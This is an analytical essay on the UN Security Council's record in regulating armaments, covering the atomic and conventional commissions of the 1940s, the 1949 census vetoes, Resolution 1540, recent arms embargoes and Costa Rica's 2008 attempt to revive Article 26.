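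Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a short draft treaty. Governments that joined would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making them, and to destroy all their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one on sharing scientific information and one on preventing the harmful use of atomic energy, which could discuss control later. His treaty did not provide for inspectors. Only the United States had stocks to destroy, about nine bombs. It used two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting.

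On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted to send the Council a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

### Which should come first

The United States argued for putting controls first because governments might cheat. An atomic bomb is small enough to hide, and a government that kept a few after everyone else had destroyed theirs could threaten any of the others. Once the United States had given up its bombs, it would also have nothing left to offer in exchange for inspection. Britain later supported this argument with the example of poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited its use, yet several countries manufactured it during the Second World War. Britain's delegate said they did not use it because they feared reprisals, not because they had legal scruples.

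The Soviet Union objected to the stages because during them the United States would keep its bombs, and could build more, while foreign officials surveyed Soviet mines and took over Soviet plants. The authority's members would decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted among them, as it already was in the commission. It also objected that foreign managers could decide how much atomic power the Soviet economy would have.

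Both governments described their own risks accurately, but the Americans tended to pass over a difference between the two concessions. A country that destroys its bombs can build new ones if the agreement fails, particularly if it still has the factories and engineers, but it can't take back information once it has let surveyors map its mines and industrial sites. In 1946 such a map was also a list of bombing targets. So the Soviet Union would have made its most irreversible concession at the beginning, while the United States would have made its concession at the end.

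Even so, the Soviet sequence was the weaker of the two. The Soviet government had been working on a bomb since 1943 and had made it an urgent priority in August 1945. A ban without inspectors would have removed the American bombs and left this programme running, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could have proved it. The United States could have offered a fairer version of its own sequence, for instance by halting bomb production when the survey of raw materials began, but it never did. Such an offer probably would not have won Soviet agreement, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and effective inspections at any early stage would have stopped him getting one.

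The two positions moved closer. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that could inspect atomic plants periodically and carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation, although governments would keep ownership of the plants. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union stopped demanding that the ban come first and proposed that treaties on the ban and on control take effect at the same time. The majority replied that the ban would still come before effective control, because an inspectorate would need years to recruit staff and reach every site, and until then the ban would depend on trust.

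The dispute over punishment probably got more attention than it deserved. If a great power was caught building bombs and refused to stop, the only punishment that could work was war, and governments would decide on that for themselves whatever the voting rules were. The veto mattered more when the violator was a smaller state with a permanent member's protection. In 1948 Poland proposed a control body in which no permanent member could veto an inspection. According to the UN General Assembly's summary of the debate, the Polish delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, then complained that the Americans had switched to objecting to the veto in the Council. His complaint was fair, but so was the American objection, because an inspector's report of a violation would have gone to the Council, where the violator's ally could block any response.

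On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have approved the atomic commission's reports. On 4 November the General Assembly, in its resolution *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), approved the majority's proposals as the "necessary basis" for control and expressed deep concern at the impasse. It asked the permanent members and Canada to look for common ground. The commission met again, but in its last resolutions, which the United Nations dates to 29 July 1949, it decided that further discussion was pointless until those six governments had something to report. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, and in October the six governments reported that they still disagreed on fundamentals.

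### The conventional commission's principles and its definition

The Commission for Conventional Armaments missed its mid-May 1947 deadline for proposals, and the Council did not approve its plan of work until 8 July. Under the plan, the members would first settle which weapons they were responsible for, then agree on general principles, then consider safeguards, and only then draft proposals for regulating or reducing armaments.

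The commission never reached the fourth item in its plan of work. In *Safeguards Essential to the Regulation and Reduction of Conventional Armaments* (December 1947), Dean Rusk told the acting US secretary of state that the commission's working committee would probably take up safeguards "in the near future". Nearly two years later, *Regulation of Conventional Armaments*, a confidential US State Department position paper, still listed safeguards as the next item. American delegates were to oppose skipping ahead to proposals for reductions. If another government introduced a specific disarmament proposal in the Assembly, they were to steer it to the Council and then to the commission. There it would be considered under the same plan of work, which could have delayed it for a long time.

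The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments (1948) completed the first two items at its meeting of 12 August 1948, by majority vote. Its principles, which it tied explicitly to Article 26, required a system of regulation to include, from the start, every state with substantial military resources. To achieve the "least diversion" of resources, the system would limit each country to the forces needed to meet its obligations and protect its rights under the Charter. The commission also called for enforcement against violators and for international supervision that could detect violations promptly with minimal interference in national life.

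The most consequential principle was that regulation could begin only in an atmosphere of international confidence and security. As examples of what this required, the commission listed the Article 43 troop agreements, international control of atomic energy, and peace settlements with Germany and Japan.

The majority's conditions had a respectable basis, since the Charter itself put security first. But they made the commission's work depend on two bodies that had already failed. The Military Staff Committee had reported its deadlock six weeks earlier, and the atomic talks had also broken down. Taken literally, the condition about Germany would have delayed regulation until 1990, and the one about Article 43 would still be delaying it. The commission did expect that early limits on weapons could themselves increase confidence and lead to further limits, but it could not say how to get the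 first ones.

Its definition of weapons of mass destruction has lasted longer, although the commission wrote it for a narrow administrative purpose. The Assembly had assigned "major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" to the Atomic Energy Commission without explaining the phrase. Resolution 18 excluded those weapons from the new commission's work, so its members had to define them to know what remained. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), they listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any weapon developed in future with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list.

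The last part was included for a practical reason. Britain had warned in 1946 that if governments banned only the atomic bomb, some state might turn out to have an even more dangerous weapon. A closed list would have needed a new negotiation for each invention. The commission's test depends on how much destruction a weapon causes, not on how it works, which is why lawyers can now ask whether it might extend to AI. But the weapons on the list differ enormously in how many people they kill, and the commission set no threshold and named nobody to decide what counts as comparable.

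The Council never endorsed the commission's findings. According to the State Department's paper, the Soviet Union vetoed their approval on 11 October 1949. The Council then passed the report to the Assembly for information only. The definition therefore began as the majority view of a subordinate body, and whatever authority it has comes from later use, including the Assembly's decision to reaffirm it in 1977.

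### The Soviet proposal to cut forces by a third

In September 1948 the Soviet Union made a much simpler proposal. It asked the Assembly to recommend that the five permanent members cut their land, naval and air forces by one third within a year. The draft would also have prohibited atomic weapons as weapons of aggression and created a control body within the framework of the Security Council. The Soviet delegation later revised it to require governments to give the control body full official data on their forces, according to the UN General Assembly's report on the debate, *Prohibition of the Atomic Weapon and Reduction by One-Third of the Armaments* (1948).

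Cutting every country's forces by the same percentage preserves existing advantages, even though it looks fair. Suppose one country has three million soldiers and another has 600,000. After both cut a third, they have two million and 400,000, and the larger army is still five times the size of the smaller. If the second country also has to give up the atomic bombs it was relying on to offset the difference, it is worse off than before. Western governments saw their own position in roughly this way.

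The result also depended heavily on the starting date. The Soviet draft applied to present forces, while Poland suggested the level on 1 January 1948 and Lebanon the level in 1945. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and under 1.5 million by 1948, so under the Lebanese version it could have claimed that it had already cut far more than required. Nobody could reliably do the same calculation for the Soviet Union, because it did not publish its figures.

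The Assembly's political committee rejected the Soviet draft by 35 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It adopted a Belgian revision of a French proposal by 40 votes to 6, with 1 abstention, and this text became resolution 192 (III) on 19 November. The resolution's supporters argued that no reduction was possible until governments had exact, verified information about one another's forces. They asked the commission to start with proposals for an international body to receive, check and publish that information.

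The committee also argued about whether disarmament had to wait for better relations. The Belgian text asked for concrete results "as soon as the improvement in the international atmosphere permits". Syria and Australia thought this contradicted the rest of the text, because it seemed to suspend the work that the next paragraph assigned to the commission. Australia's amendment to delete the phrase lost by 21 votes to 14, but the committee accepted Syria's proposal to change it to "as soon as possible". This removed the condition from that paragraph, but the August principles still contained it.

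### The census of 1949

France had worked out the basic method in October 1948. Governments would periodically declare their troops and conventional weapons to a control organ, its inspectors would check items on site, and the Secretary-General would publish the results. The Council sent the Assembly's request to the commission on 10 February 1949. The vote was nine to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine (then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat) abstaining, according to the page that also prints the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 11 October 1949* (1949). The commission adopted a detailed plan on 1 August 1949.

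The plan would not have reduced any country's forces, but its supporters saw it as a necessary first step toward any later limit. Britain's delegate, Alexander Cadogan, asked how anyone could begin to reduce armaments without knowing what armaments there were. He added that every state would have to supply the same information and accept the same inspections.

The Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, called the plan an attempt to "ferret out information" about Soviet forces without disclosing anything about atomic weapons, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Disarmament Proposal* reported from New York. This was a reasonable description of its effect. Western countries already published much of their military data, so they would have learned far more from the census than they revealed. Atomic weapons were outside the commission's remit because the United States had insisted on excluding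 them in 1947. Ukraine's delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, argued that figures without arms reductions would be useful only to intelligence services.

Malik instead called for the permanent members to supply full information on all their forces and weapons, including atomic ones. Truman had announced the Soviet atomic test less than three weeks earlier, and the Soviet Union must have had hardly any bombs. But Malik's proposal had no provision for verification, so the Soviet Union could have declared any number.

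The Council voted on 18 October 1949. The votes in the table come from the UN Security Council's *452nd Meeting* (1949).

| Draft, in order of voting | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French draft approving the census plan | 9 | 2 | 0 | Soviet veto |
| Soviet draft on information about all weapons, including atomic | 3 | 1 | 7 | Fell short of seven votes |
| Second French draft, on information about conventional forces | 8 | 2 | 1 | Soviet veto |
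| Third French draft, sending the plan and the records to the Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 | Adopted |

Malik had warned before the first vote that the only purpose of holding it was to provoke a Soviet veto, and that the Council could send the documents to the Assembly without one. The third French draft did this after two vetoes, and Manuilsky compared it to mustard after dinner. The French delegate insisted that he only wanted the Assembly to have accurate information. The State Department's paper suggests that Malik was partly right about the Americans. They were to support the census plan in the Assembly but oppose any recommendation to draft an agreement on it unless the Soviet Union changed its attitude. By then they expected the plan to produce little more than a record of Soviet refusal.

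The vote on the Soviet draft also shows how little the Western governments needed the veto. Britain, France and the United States abstained, as did four elected members, so the draft got only three of the seven votes it required. A majority could defeat a proposal by abstaining, but the Soviet Union, which usually had two votes out of eleven, could defeat one only with a formal veto. The official record therefore makes the Soviet Union look like the sole obstacle to an agreement, though it was only the larger one.

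At the start of the same meeting, the Council's president, Warren Austin of the United States, had reported on a separate attempt to limit use of the veto. The Assembly had asked the permanent members to agree on decisions they would not block. They had met that day and the day before and failed to agree on any, though they accepted the principle of consulting one another before important votes. In December the Assembly approved the census plan by 44 votes to 5, but no government carried it out.

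### The walkout and the end of both commissions

The Soviet Union walked out of the Council in January 1950 to protest the presence of the Nationalist government of China, which had lost the civil war and withdrawn to Taiwan but still held China's seat. Soviet delegates left the six-power atomic talks the same month over the same issue, and the Commission for Conventional Armaments in April. This ended serious work in both, since the main purpose of any plan was to limit the two strongest military powers and one of them was no longer taking part.

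Malik returned to the Council in August, after North Korea had invaded the South and the Council had used his absence to authorise a military response. Governments were rearming, and the commissions had nothing to negotiate. In October Truman suggested merging the two commissions, and a committee of twelve states recommended it. On 11 January 1952 the Assembly adopted resolution 502 (VI), which dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission and transferred both sets of tasks to a new Disarmament Commission under the Security Council. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* reprints the resolution. The other commission belonged to the Council, which had to dissolve it separately. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 30 January 1952* (1952) did so in a single sentence, giving the Assembly's recommendation as the only reason.

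### Which obstacles belonged to the Cold War

The dispute over China's seat, the American atomic monopoly and the voting pattern were all specific to the period. The monopoly gave the United States and the Soviet Union such different things to lose that almost any sequence of steps looked unfair to one of them. A government that expects to lose every vote nine to two also has little reason to accept a control body that decides by majority, however well its rules are written.

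The Soviet Union also eventually became less secretive about its conventional forces. In 1990 the countries of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. They exchanged detailed figures on these weapons and let foreign inspectors check them. France had proposed much the same combination of declarations and inspections in 1948. The Soviet government accepted it when it wanted a smaller army for its own reasons. The two alliances negotiated the treaty outside the Security Council.

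Other difficulties had little to do with the Soviet Union or the bomb. Inspection always reveals more than whether a country is complying, so a secretive government gives up more secrets by accepting it than an open one does. Somebody has to make the first concession, and some concessions are much harder to reverse than others. When material or equipment has both civilian and military uses, inspectors need access to civilian industry, and owners will resist that for commercial as well as military reasons. Assigning different weapons to separate negotiating bodies simplifies each negotiation but prevents a country ahead in one category from trading its lead for restraint in another.

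In the Council, the states whose weapons most needed regulating could also veto a plan before any other government had the chance to accept or refuse it.

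## How disarmament moved to the General Assembly, and what the Council kept

The Disarmament Commission, which replaced the two failed commissions in January 1952, appeared to continue the Council's work. It was formally under the Council, had the same members as the Atomic Energy Commission, and had a mandate to draft treaties covering atomic and conventional weapons together.

But in resolution 502 (VI) the Assembly gave the Council almost nothing to do. According to the United Nations yearbook, the commission would send its reports to the Council and the Assembly only "for information". Once part of a treaty was ready, the Secretary-General would invite all states to a conference on it. The Council did not have to approve the draft, so no permanent member could veto it at that stage. The Assembly was now directing work that Article 26 assigns to the Council.

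Avoiding the veto did not help much. The resolution passed by 42 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed it because it did not ban atomic weapons outright. When Iraq asked in committee whether the Soviet Union would cooperate if it lost the vote, the Soviet delegate answered that his government would take part in the commission but would not accept the text as a basis for its work. India abstained, arguing that no plan could succeed until the most heavily armed powers agreed on fundamentals. India was right. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* (2008), the commission produced nothing of substance and had almost stopped meeting by the end of the 1950s.

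### The Geneva committees and the 1978 machinery

In 1960 the great powers moved the negotiations to a Ten-Nation Committee in Geneva, with five countries from each Cold War alliance. Two years later eight non-aligned countries were added to form the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. A larger Conference of the Committee on Disarmament replaced it in 1969. None of these bodies belonged to the Council, and their membership differed from the Council's. France left its seat empty from 1962, and China had no seat.

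The Assembly set up the present arrangement at its first special session on disarmament in 1978. Its First Committee, on which every UN member sits, prepares resolutions on disarmament. The Disarmament Commission, also open to every member, meets for three weeks each April to discuss a few subjects and recommend principles. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of about 65 states, negotiates treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *United Nations Disarmament Commission* explains that the special session made the new commission a subsidiary of the Assembly. This ended the last formal link between the Council and general disarmament talks.

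The Geneva bodies negotiated most of the major multilateral arms treaties of the period, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Seabed Treaty of 1971, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. Several of these limit the permanent members, which no Council plan has done. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for every party and provides for inspections to check compliance. The great powers could accept these treaties because each was free to refuse, and because the terms sometimes suited them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Council, and on disarmament commits them only to negotiate in good faith.

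The last treaty from this route was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which did not get through the Conference on Disarmament. The conference works by consensus, so every member has something like a veto, and India blocked the text. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but it has not entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

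The conference has completed no treaty since. Its members disagree about what to negotiate first, particularly whether to begin with nuclear disarmament or with a ban on producing more material for bombs. They agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan stopped them from carrying it out because a production ban would have left India with the larger stockpile. The Disarmament Commission was also deadlocked for 17 years, according to NTI, until it agreed on a report in 2017.

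Some governments have negotiated treaties outside the conference, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without several of the largest military powers. When three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by vote. Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in another forum, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons.

In 1991 the Assembly created a voluntary register of arms imports and exports, which is similar to but more limited than the census that the Soviet Union vetoed in 1949. Security Council Report counted 66 countries reporting to the register in 2007, about a third of the UN's members.

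The permanent members have mostly been content to leave general disarmament to the Assembly. In 2008, according to the same report, they stressed that the Council should not encroach on the Assembly's work, an argument they do not often make on other subjects. The report suggested that they wanted to keep making their own decisions about weapons, and perhaps to protect their arms exports. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because the Assembly can only make recommendations and the Conference on Disarmament cannot act without the permanent members' agreement.

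### Embargoes and the statement of January 1992

The Council kept its coercive powers under Chapter VII and has used them mainly to control the weapons of particular countries and armed groups. An arms embargo, for example, obliges every state to stop supplying a named country or group. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council went further and ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under international inspection, but no other country took on the same limits.

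On 31 January 1992 the Council's members met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. They issued a presidential statement, a text that all members agree on and the president reads out, declaring that the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction constituted a threat to international peace and security. Such statements have less legal force than resolutions, and this one obliged nobody to do anything. But a "threat to the peace" is one of the findings that allow the Council to act under Chapter VII, and the Council had now applied the phrase to a general trend instead of a particular crisis.

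The members also called on all states to meet their existing arms control and disarmament obligations, but the threat they identified was proliferation. On this view, India, Pakistan or North Korea endangers the peace by acquiring nuclear weapons, while the permanent members don't endanger it merely by keeping theirs. There is a reasonable argument for this distinction, since each new nuclear state adds to the ways a war could start, but it also allowed the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, to agree.

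### What resolution 1540 requires

The Council turned the 1992 declaration into general obligations in 2004. Governments had written the main weapons treaties to restrain one another, with much less attention to private buyers and sellers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made them worry about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In 2003, they uncovered a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan that sold nuclear technology. President George W. Bush asked the Council that September for a resolution against proliferation.

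American and British diplomats discussed the first drafts, then brought in the other permanent members and finally the ten elected ones. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) describes an unusual open meeting on 22 April 2004 at which more than 30 states outside the Council commented on the draft. The Council made few changes afterwards and adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April.

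The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every UN member. No state may in any way support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Each state must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, and from helping or financing others who do. It must control the weapons and related materials on its territory by accounting for and guarding them, policing its borders and regulating exports.

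A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers much more than terrorists, including a company that ships chemical weapons without government permission, but it excludes a government weapons laboratory. The duty to account for and guard weapons does apply to governments' own stocks, so the permanent members also have to secure their warheads, though it doesn't limit how many they may keep.

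"Related materials" include goods with both civilian and military uses, if a relevant treaty, international arrangement or national control list covers them. This was contentious because some of the lists come from small groups of supplier countries. Pakistan said nobody could impose such lists on states outside the groups. The definition of delivery systems is narrower. Early drafts covered missiles and drones "intended" to carry these weapons, but the final text covers only those "specially designed" to do so, which leaves out most ordinary missiles and drones.

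The Council also set up a committee of its own members to monitor progress, and asked every state for a first report within six months. It specified that the resolution would not alter states' rights and duties under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The resolution sets no automatic penalties for states that fail to comply.

### Why it left out the arsenals of states

The gap in the treaties explains most of Resolution 1540's focus, but many states at the open meeting also wanted disarmament included. Norway argued that destroying stockpiles was the best guarantee against terrorists getting them. The Council added one mention of disarmament obligations to the preamble, which has no binding force. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that when the Council called on states to carry out the non-proliferation treaties in full, it omitted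 the part about existing possessors giving up their weapons.

Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, objected to the Council's role altogether. According to RFE/RL, he argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the most appropriate one to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. Pakistan had an obvious interest in saying so, since Khan had publicly confessed two months earlier, but the objection does not depend on who made it. As in the 1940s, any permanent member could have vetoed a limit on its own arsenal.

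Negotiators had to cut back even the narrower resolution before all five permanent members accepted it. The United States wanted authority to stop and search ships carrying suspect cargo, but negotiators dropped this after China and others objected. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the result as a code of conduct that the permanent members could agree on.

### Was the Council legislating?

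Before 2001 the Council had generally used its binding powers on particular conflicts. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) finds that even its more adventurous measures of the 1990s, such as war crimes tribunals, were tied to specific places. After the September 2001 attacks, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to take general measures against terrorism. Resolution 1540 did the same for weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers use the term "Council legislation" for rules like these, which bind all states and are not a response to a single crisis.

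India complained that fifteen governments were making law for the other 176 and upsetting the balance between the Council and the Assembly. According to Ahlström, most of the delegations at the open meeting had reservations about the procedure, although most also supported the aim. Some wanted governments to negotiate a treaty that states could choose whether to join.

The sponsors replied that a treaty would take too long. USINFO's *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) reported that the American ambassador called a resolution the quickest way to meet the threat. This is a decent argument for acting in 2004, but a weaker one for permanent rules. The Council could have set an expiry date while governments negotiated a treaty, but did not. The sponsors had a better answer on consent, since every member of the Council, including Pakistan, voted in favour.

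Pakistan also feared that a Chapter VII resolution might later serve as an excuse for war. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier, relying on previous Council resolutions. Britain assured the meeting that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree that the text does not authorise force, because it lacks the wording the Council normally uses to do so.

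Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution clearly unlawful. Article 39 does not say that a threat to the peace must be a specific event, and the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The hardest objection to answer is based on Article 26. *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007) presents the resolution as confusing two powers. Chapter VII, it argues, is for enforcement, while Article 26 governs new rules on weapons and requires the Council to submit proposals to the members. Ahlström also cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that states are bound only by limits on armaments they have accepted.

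The Article 26 objection seems weaker against Resolution 1540 than against some possible future resolutions. Resolution 1540 sets no limit on any government's weapons. It mostly concerns what private people may do and how carefully governments guard what they have, so its defenders can say that it does not regulate the level of armaments at all. That defence would not work for a resolution ordering every state to cut its missiles by a third.

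No court is likely to settle the argument, because none has general authority to review the Council's decisions. Ahlström therefore looks at whether states carried the resolution out. Only 59 of the UN's 191 members reported by the deadline in October 2004. By April 2006, 129 had reported. Of those, 80 had some export controls on the relevant goods, but only 36 had laws against non-state actors acquiring delivery systems. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, over half of them in Africa. They probably lacked officials and money more than they refused to recognise the resolution. The Council set up the monitoring committee for two years and has repeatedly extended it, most recently until 2032.

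Resolution 1540 is the main alternative to an Article 26 plan because it shows that the Council can make general rules about weapons quickly, without waiting for states to ratify them. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade, partly because of the reaction to Resolution 1540.

### How the Council uses arms control now

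Most of the Council's current work on weapons concerns rifles, ammunition and explosives in particular conflicts. Gill (2026), in *Examining the Security Council's Use of Conventional Arms Control*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists twelve tools the Council uses. They include arms embargoes, ceasefires, mine clearance, programmes to disarm fighters, and better management of government weapon stores. Since 2018 the Council has increasingly set benchmarks that a country must meet for an embargo to be eased or lifted.

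The Council can impose an arms embargo when its members agree, as it did in Haiti. In October 2022 they unanimously created a sanctions regime against the country's gangs that included an embargo. China, usually wary of sanctions, had been the first to call for them. But in July 2024 the Council noted that gangs were still obtaining weapons, partly because the institutions meant to enforce the embargo did not know its terms.

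Agreement on South Sudan has been harder to keep. The Council has embargoed arms to the country since 2018, and in May 2025 it renewed the embargo with nine votes, the minimum required. China, Russia, Pakistan and all three African members abstained. Critics argued that the embargo left the government unable to build an effective army or protect its people, and the African Union had recommended lifting it. The dispute concerns self-defence, which most governments would also raise first in objecting to a general limit on armaments.

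Gill interviewed diplomats and UN officials about what holds the Council back. They cited worries about sovereignty, a lack of money and expertise, and geopolitical rivalry, including members' ties to the countries under discussion. When the Council decided in 2021 that peacekeepers could help monitor embargoes, India abstained because it thought the extra work would spread them too thinly and expose them to attack by smugglers.

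Some members also say that the Council is the wrong place for the subject. In a 2021 debate on small arms, Russia argued that the work belonged first in the Assembly, where every country has a vote, and that the Council should not duplicate it. The point about representation is fair, but it is a less convincing reason for inaction when a permanent member makes it, because Russia loses nothing if the work stays in a body that cannot bind it.

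The Council still often agrees despite these obstacles. Gill counts 193 unanimous resolutions among the 264 it adopted from 2020 to 2024, or 73 per cent. Many of these renewed peacekeeping missions, embargoes and other sanctions. The Council can agree to control weapons in places like Haiti, where no permanent member's own forces are at stake.

### The permanent members' own weapons

The Council has occasionally discussed the arsenals of its permanent members. At a summit chaired by President Barack Obama in September 2009, it committed itself to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs records. It set no limit on any country's stockpile and no date for reaching the goal.

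In a 2024 dispute over space weapons, which Wang cites, Council members came closer to a rule that would have mattered to the great powers. The United States, which suspected Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, proposed a resolution with Japan in April. It would have affirmed the existing treaty ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a text against placing weapons of any kind in space, which would also have affected American plans. In May seven members voted for it and seven, including the United States, Britain and France, voted against. It failed without a veto because it needed nine votes.

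## Costa Rica's attempt to revive Article 26 in 2008 and what followed

Costa Rica presided over the Security Council in November 2008 and used the month to raise Article 26, which the Council had not discussed for more than half a century. It wanted the members to start on the plans the Charter had required of them since 1945. After a day of speeches on 19 November, the members agreed on a presidential statement that repeats part of Article 26 without naming it, but no plan followed.

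### A Council president without an army

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members. It carries little formal power, but the president organises the month's work and can propose subjects that the permanent members would not have raised. Armaments were an obvious choice for Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. PNND, an international network of parliamentarians for nuclear disarmament, credits the country with an important role in demilitarising Central America. Costa Rica's president, Óscar Arias, had won the 1987 Nobel Peace Prize for a plan to end the region's civil wars.

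Jorge Urbina, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, briefed journalists on 4 November. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President*, he said that Costa Rica and Panama, the two Council members without armies, had some "moral authority" on the subject. That was true only up to a point, because a government with no army gives up nothing when it proposes limits on military spending, and a diplomat from a more dangerous region could answer that Costa Rica was lucky to have less threatening neighbours.

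In December 1948, less than two weeks after Costa Rica's government announced the end of the army, armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under a new regional defence treaty. The organisation sent a commission to investigate, and the invasion soon collapsed. So a small country managed without an army partly because its region protected it, and Urbina's proposals in 2008 would have applied much the same idea elsewhere. That would not be easy, because Central America had one dominant power nearby that wanted the fighting to stop.

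Urbina also had tactical reasons for choosing Article 26. He told the journalists that it was hard to get the Council to discuss development, and that Article 26 offered a way to raise it because it connects peace with government spending. The timing also helped, since the General Assembly was working towards an arms trade treaty that Costa Rica and six other countries had proposed in 2006. Urbina said the Assembly's job was to formulate general arms control policies and the Council's was to make specific plans, which implied that only the Assembly was doing its share.

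He called Article 26 the "forgotten Article" and said the Council had not worked on it since 1947. This was slightly unfair, because the Council had voted on the census of armaments in October 1949.

Urbina's main example was the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty, hunger and disease by 2015. He put their cost at $72 billion a year, which was a little over 5 per cent of world military spending in 2007. He said governments could find the money in their military budgets if they felt safe enough. Most of Costa Rica's written proposal was about how to meet that condition, which was the difficult part.

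### The resource argument

Nine days before the debate, Urbina sent the Council a concept paper of 21 short paragraphs (*Letter dated 10 November 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica*, 2008). He argued that the Cold War had prevented the Council from carrying out Article 26 for some forty years, that this excuse had ended in the 1990s, and that it was now "entirely appropriate and indeed necessary" to return to the task. He did not explain why the Council produced no plan in the 1990s, when the permanent members got on better than at any time before or since. The most likely explanation is that they still wanted to keep control of their own weapons after the Cold War ended.

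The economic argument rests on one remark, that without international coordination "military spending is liable to be excessive". The reasoning is familiar from economics. Suppose two neighbours each spend $1 billion a year on their forces, mostly because the other does. If both cut to $600 million, neither is weaker against the other, and together they free $800 million a year. But a government that cuts alone becomes weaker, and it can't be sure that its neighbour will follow. Without a commitment that each can believe, both go on spending more than either would like.

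This works best where two countries arm mainly against each other. A government that buys weapons to fight rebels, to keep its own generals content or to deter a power on another continent gains much less from its neighbour's restraint. Urbina did not distinguish between these cases, although the first two motives are common in the poorer countries that worried him most.

Money saved on weapons does not automatically reach schools and clinics. Ray Acheson, who strongly supported Article 26, conceded in the PeaceLink essay that disarmament can be expensive and that governments may spend the savings on something else. Some of the comparisons campaigners used at the time were also too loose to satisfy a finance minister, though their general point holds. The essay compares the $163 million price of a small American warship with the cost of nine years of school for 6.8 million Afghan children,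 which works out at less than $3 per child per year.

### Regional limits, with the Council as guarantor

Urbina proposed a regional remedy in which the countries of a "neighbourhood" would agree on levels of military spending and keep to them, while the Council and regional organisations acted as "effective guarantors of compliance". He argued that this would give each country more security for less money than the "more precarious peace of mutual deterrence". Neighbours also understand the causes of their own conflicts better than diplomats in New York do. Chapter VIII of the Charter already provides for the Council to work with regional organisations.

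Some evidence supported starting with regions. Security Council Report noted that progress on regulating armaments had mostly come from regional arrangements or groups of like-minded states. Its examples included nuclear-weapon-free zones, of which there were five by 2008, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which set ceilings of 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured vehicles and 13,600 combat aircraft. But Russia had suspended its participation in the European treaty in December 2007, less than a year before Urbina wrote. The treaty also limited equipment, which inspectors can count, whereas Urbina proposed to limit spending.

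A budget ceiling fits the opening words of Article 26 well, since "least diversion" is about resources, but it fits less well with the Council's task of planning a system to regulate armaments. Spending ceilings are also hard to check, because governments can pay for weapons out of other ministries' budgets or out of oil revenue that never appears in a budget. Two neighbours with equal budgets might still be very unequal in strength, since a conscript army costs less than a professional one of the same size, and the same sum buys many more soldiers in a poor country than in a rich one.

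The guarantors would also have needed reliable figures on military spending, but according to PeaceLink, fewer than a third of UN members took part in the UN's voluntary reporting scheme in any given year. The Council had faced this problem in 1949, when most Council members thought that a verified count had to come before any limit. Urbina called for more consistent monitoring of treaties in general but did not propose a census of military budgets or inspectors to carry one out.

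He also did not say what a guarantor would do. It could publish the figures, impose sanctions on a country that overspent, or defend a country that was attacked after keeping its promise. Only a promise of defence could replace an army, and it is the hardest to make. Any permanent member could veto action against an ally, so a country whose rival was allied with a permanent member would be unwise to rely on the Council. In 1948, by contrast, Costa Rica had appealed to an organisation in which no member had a veto.

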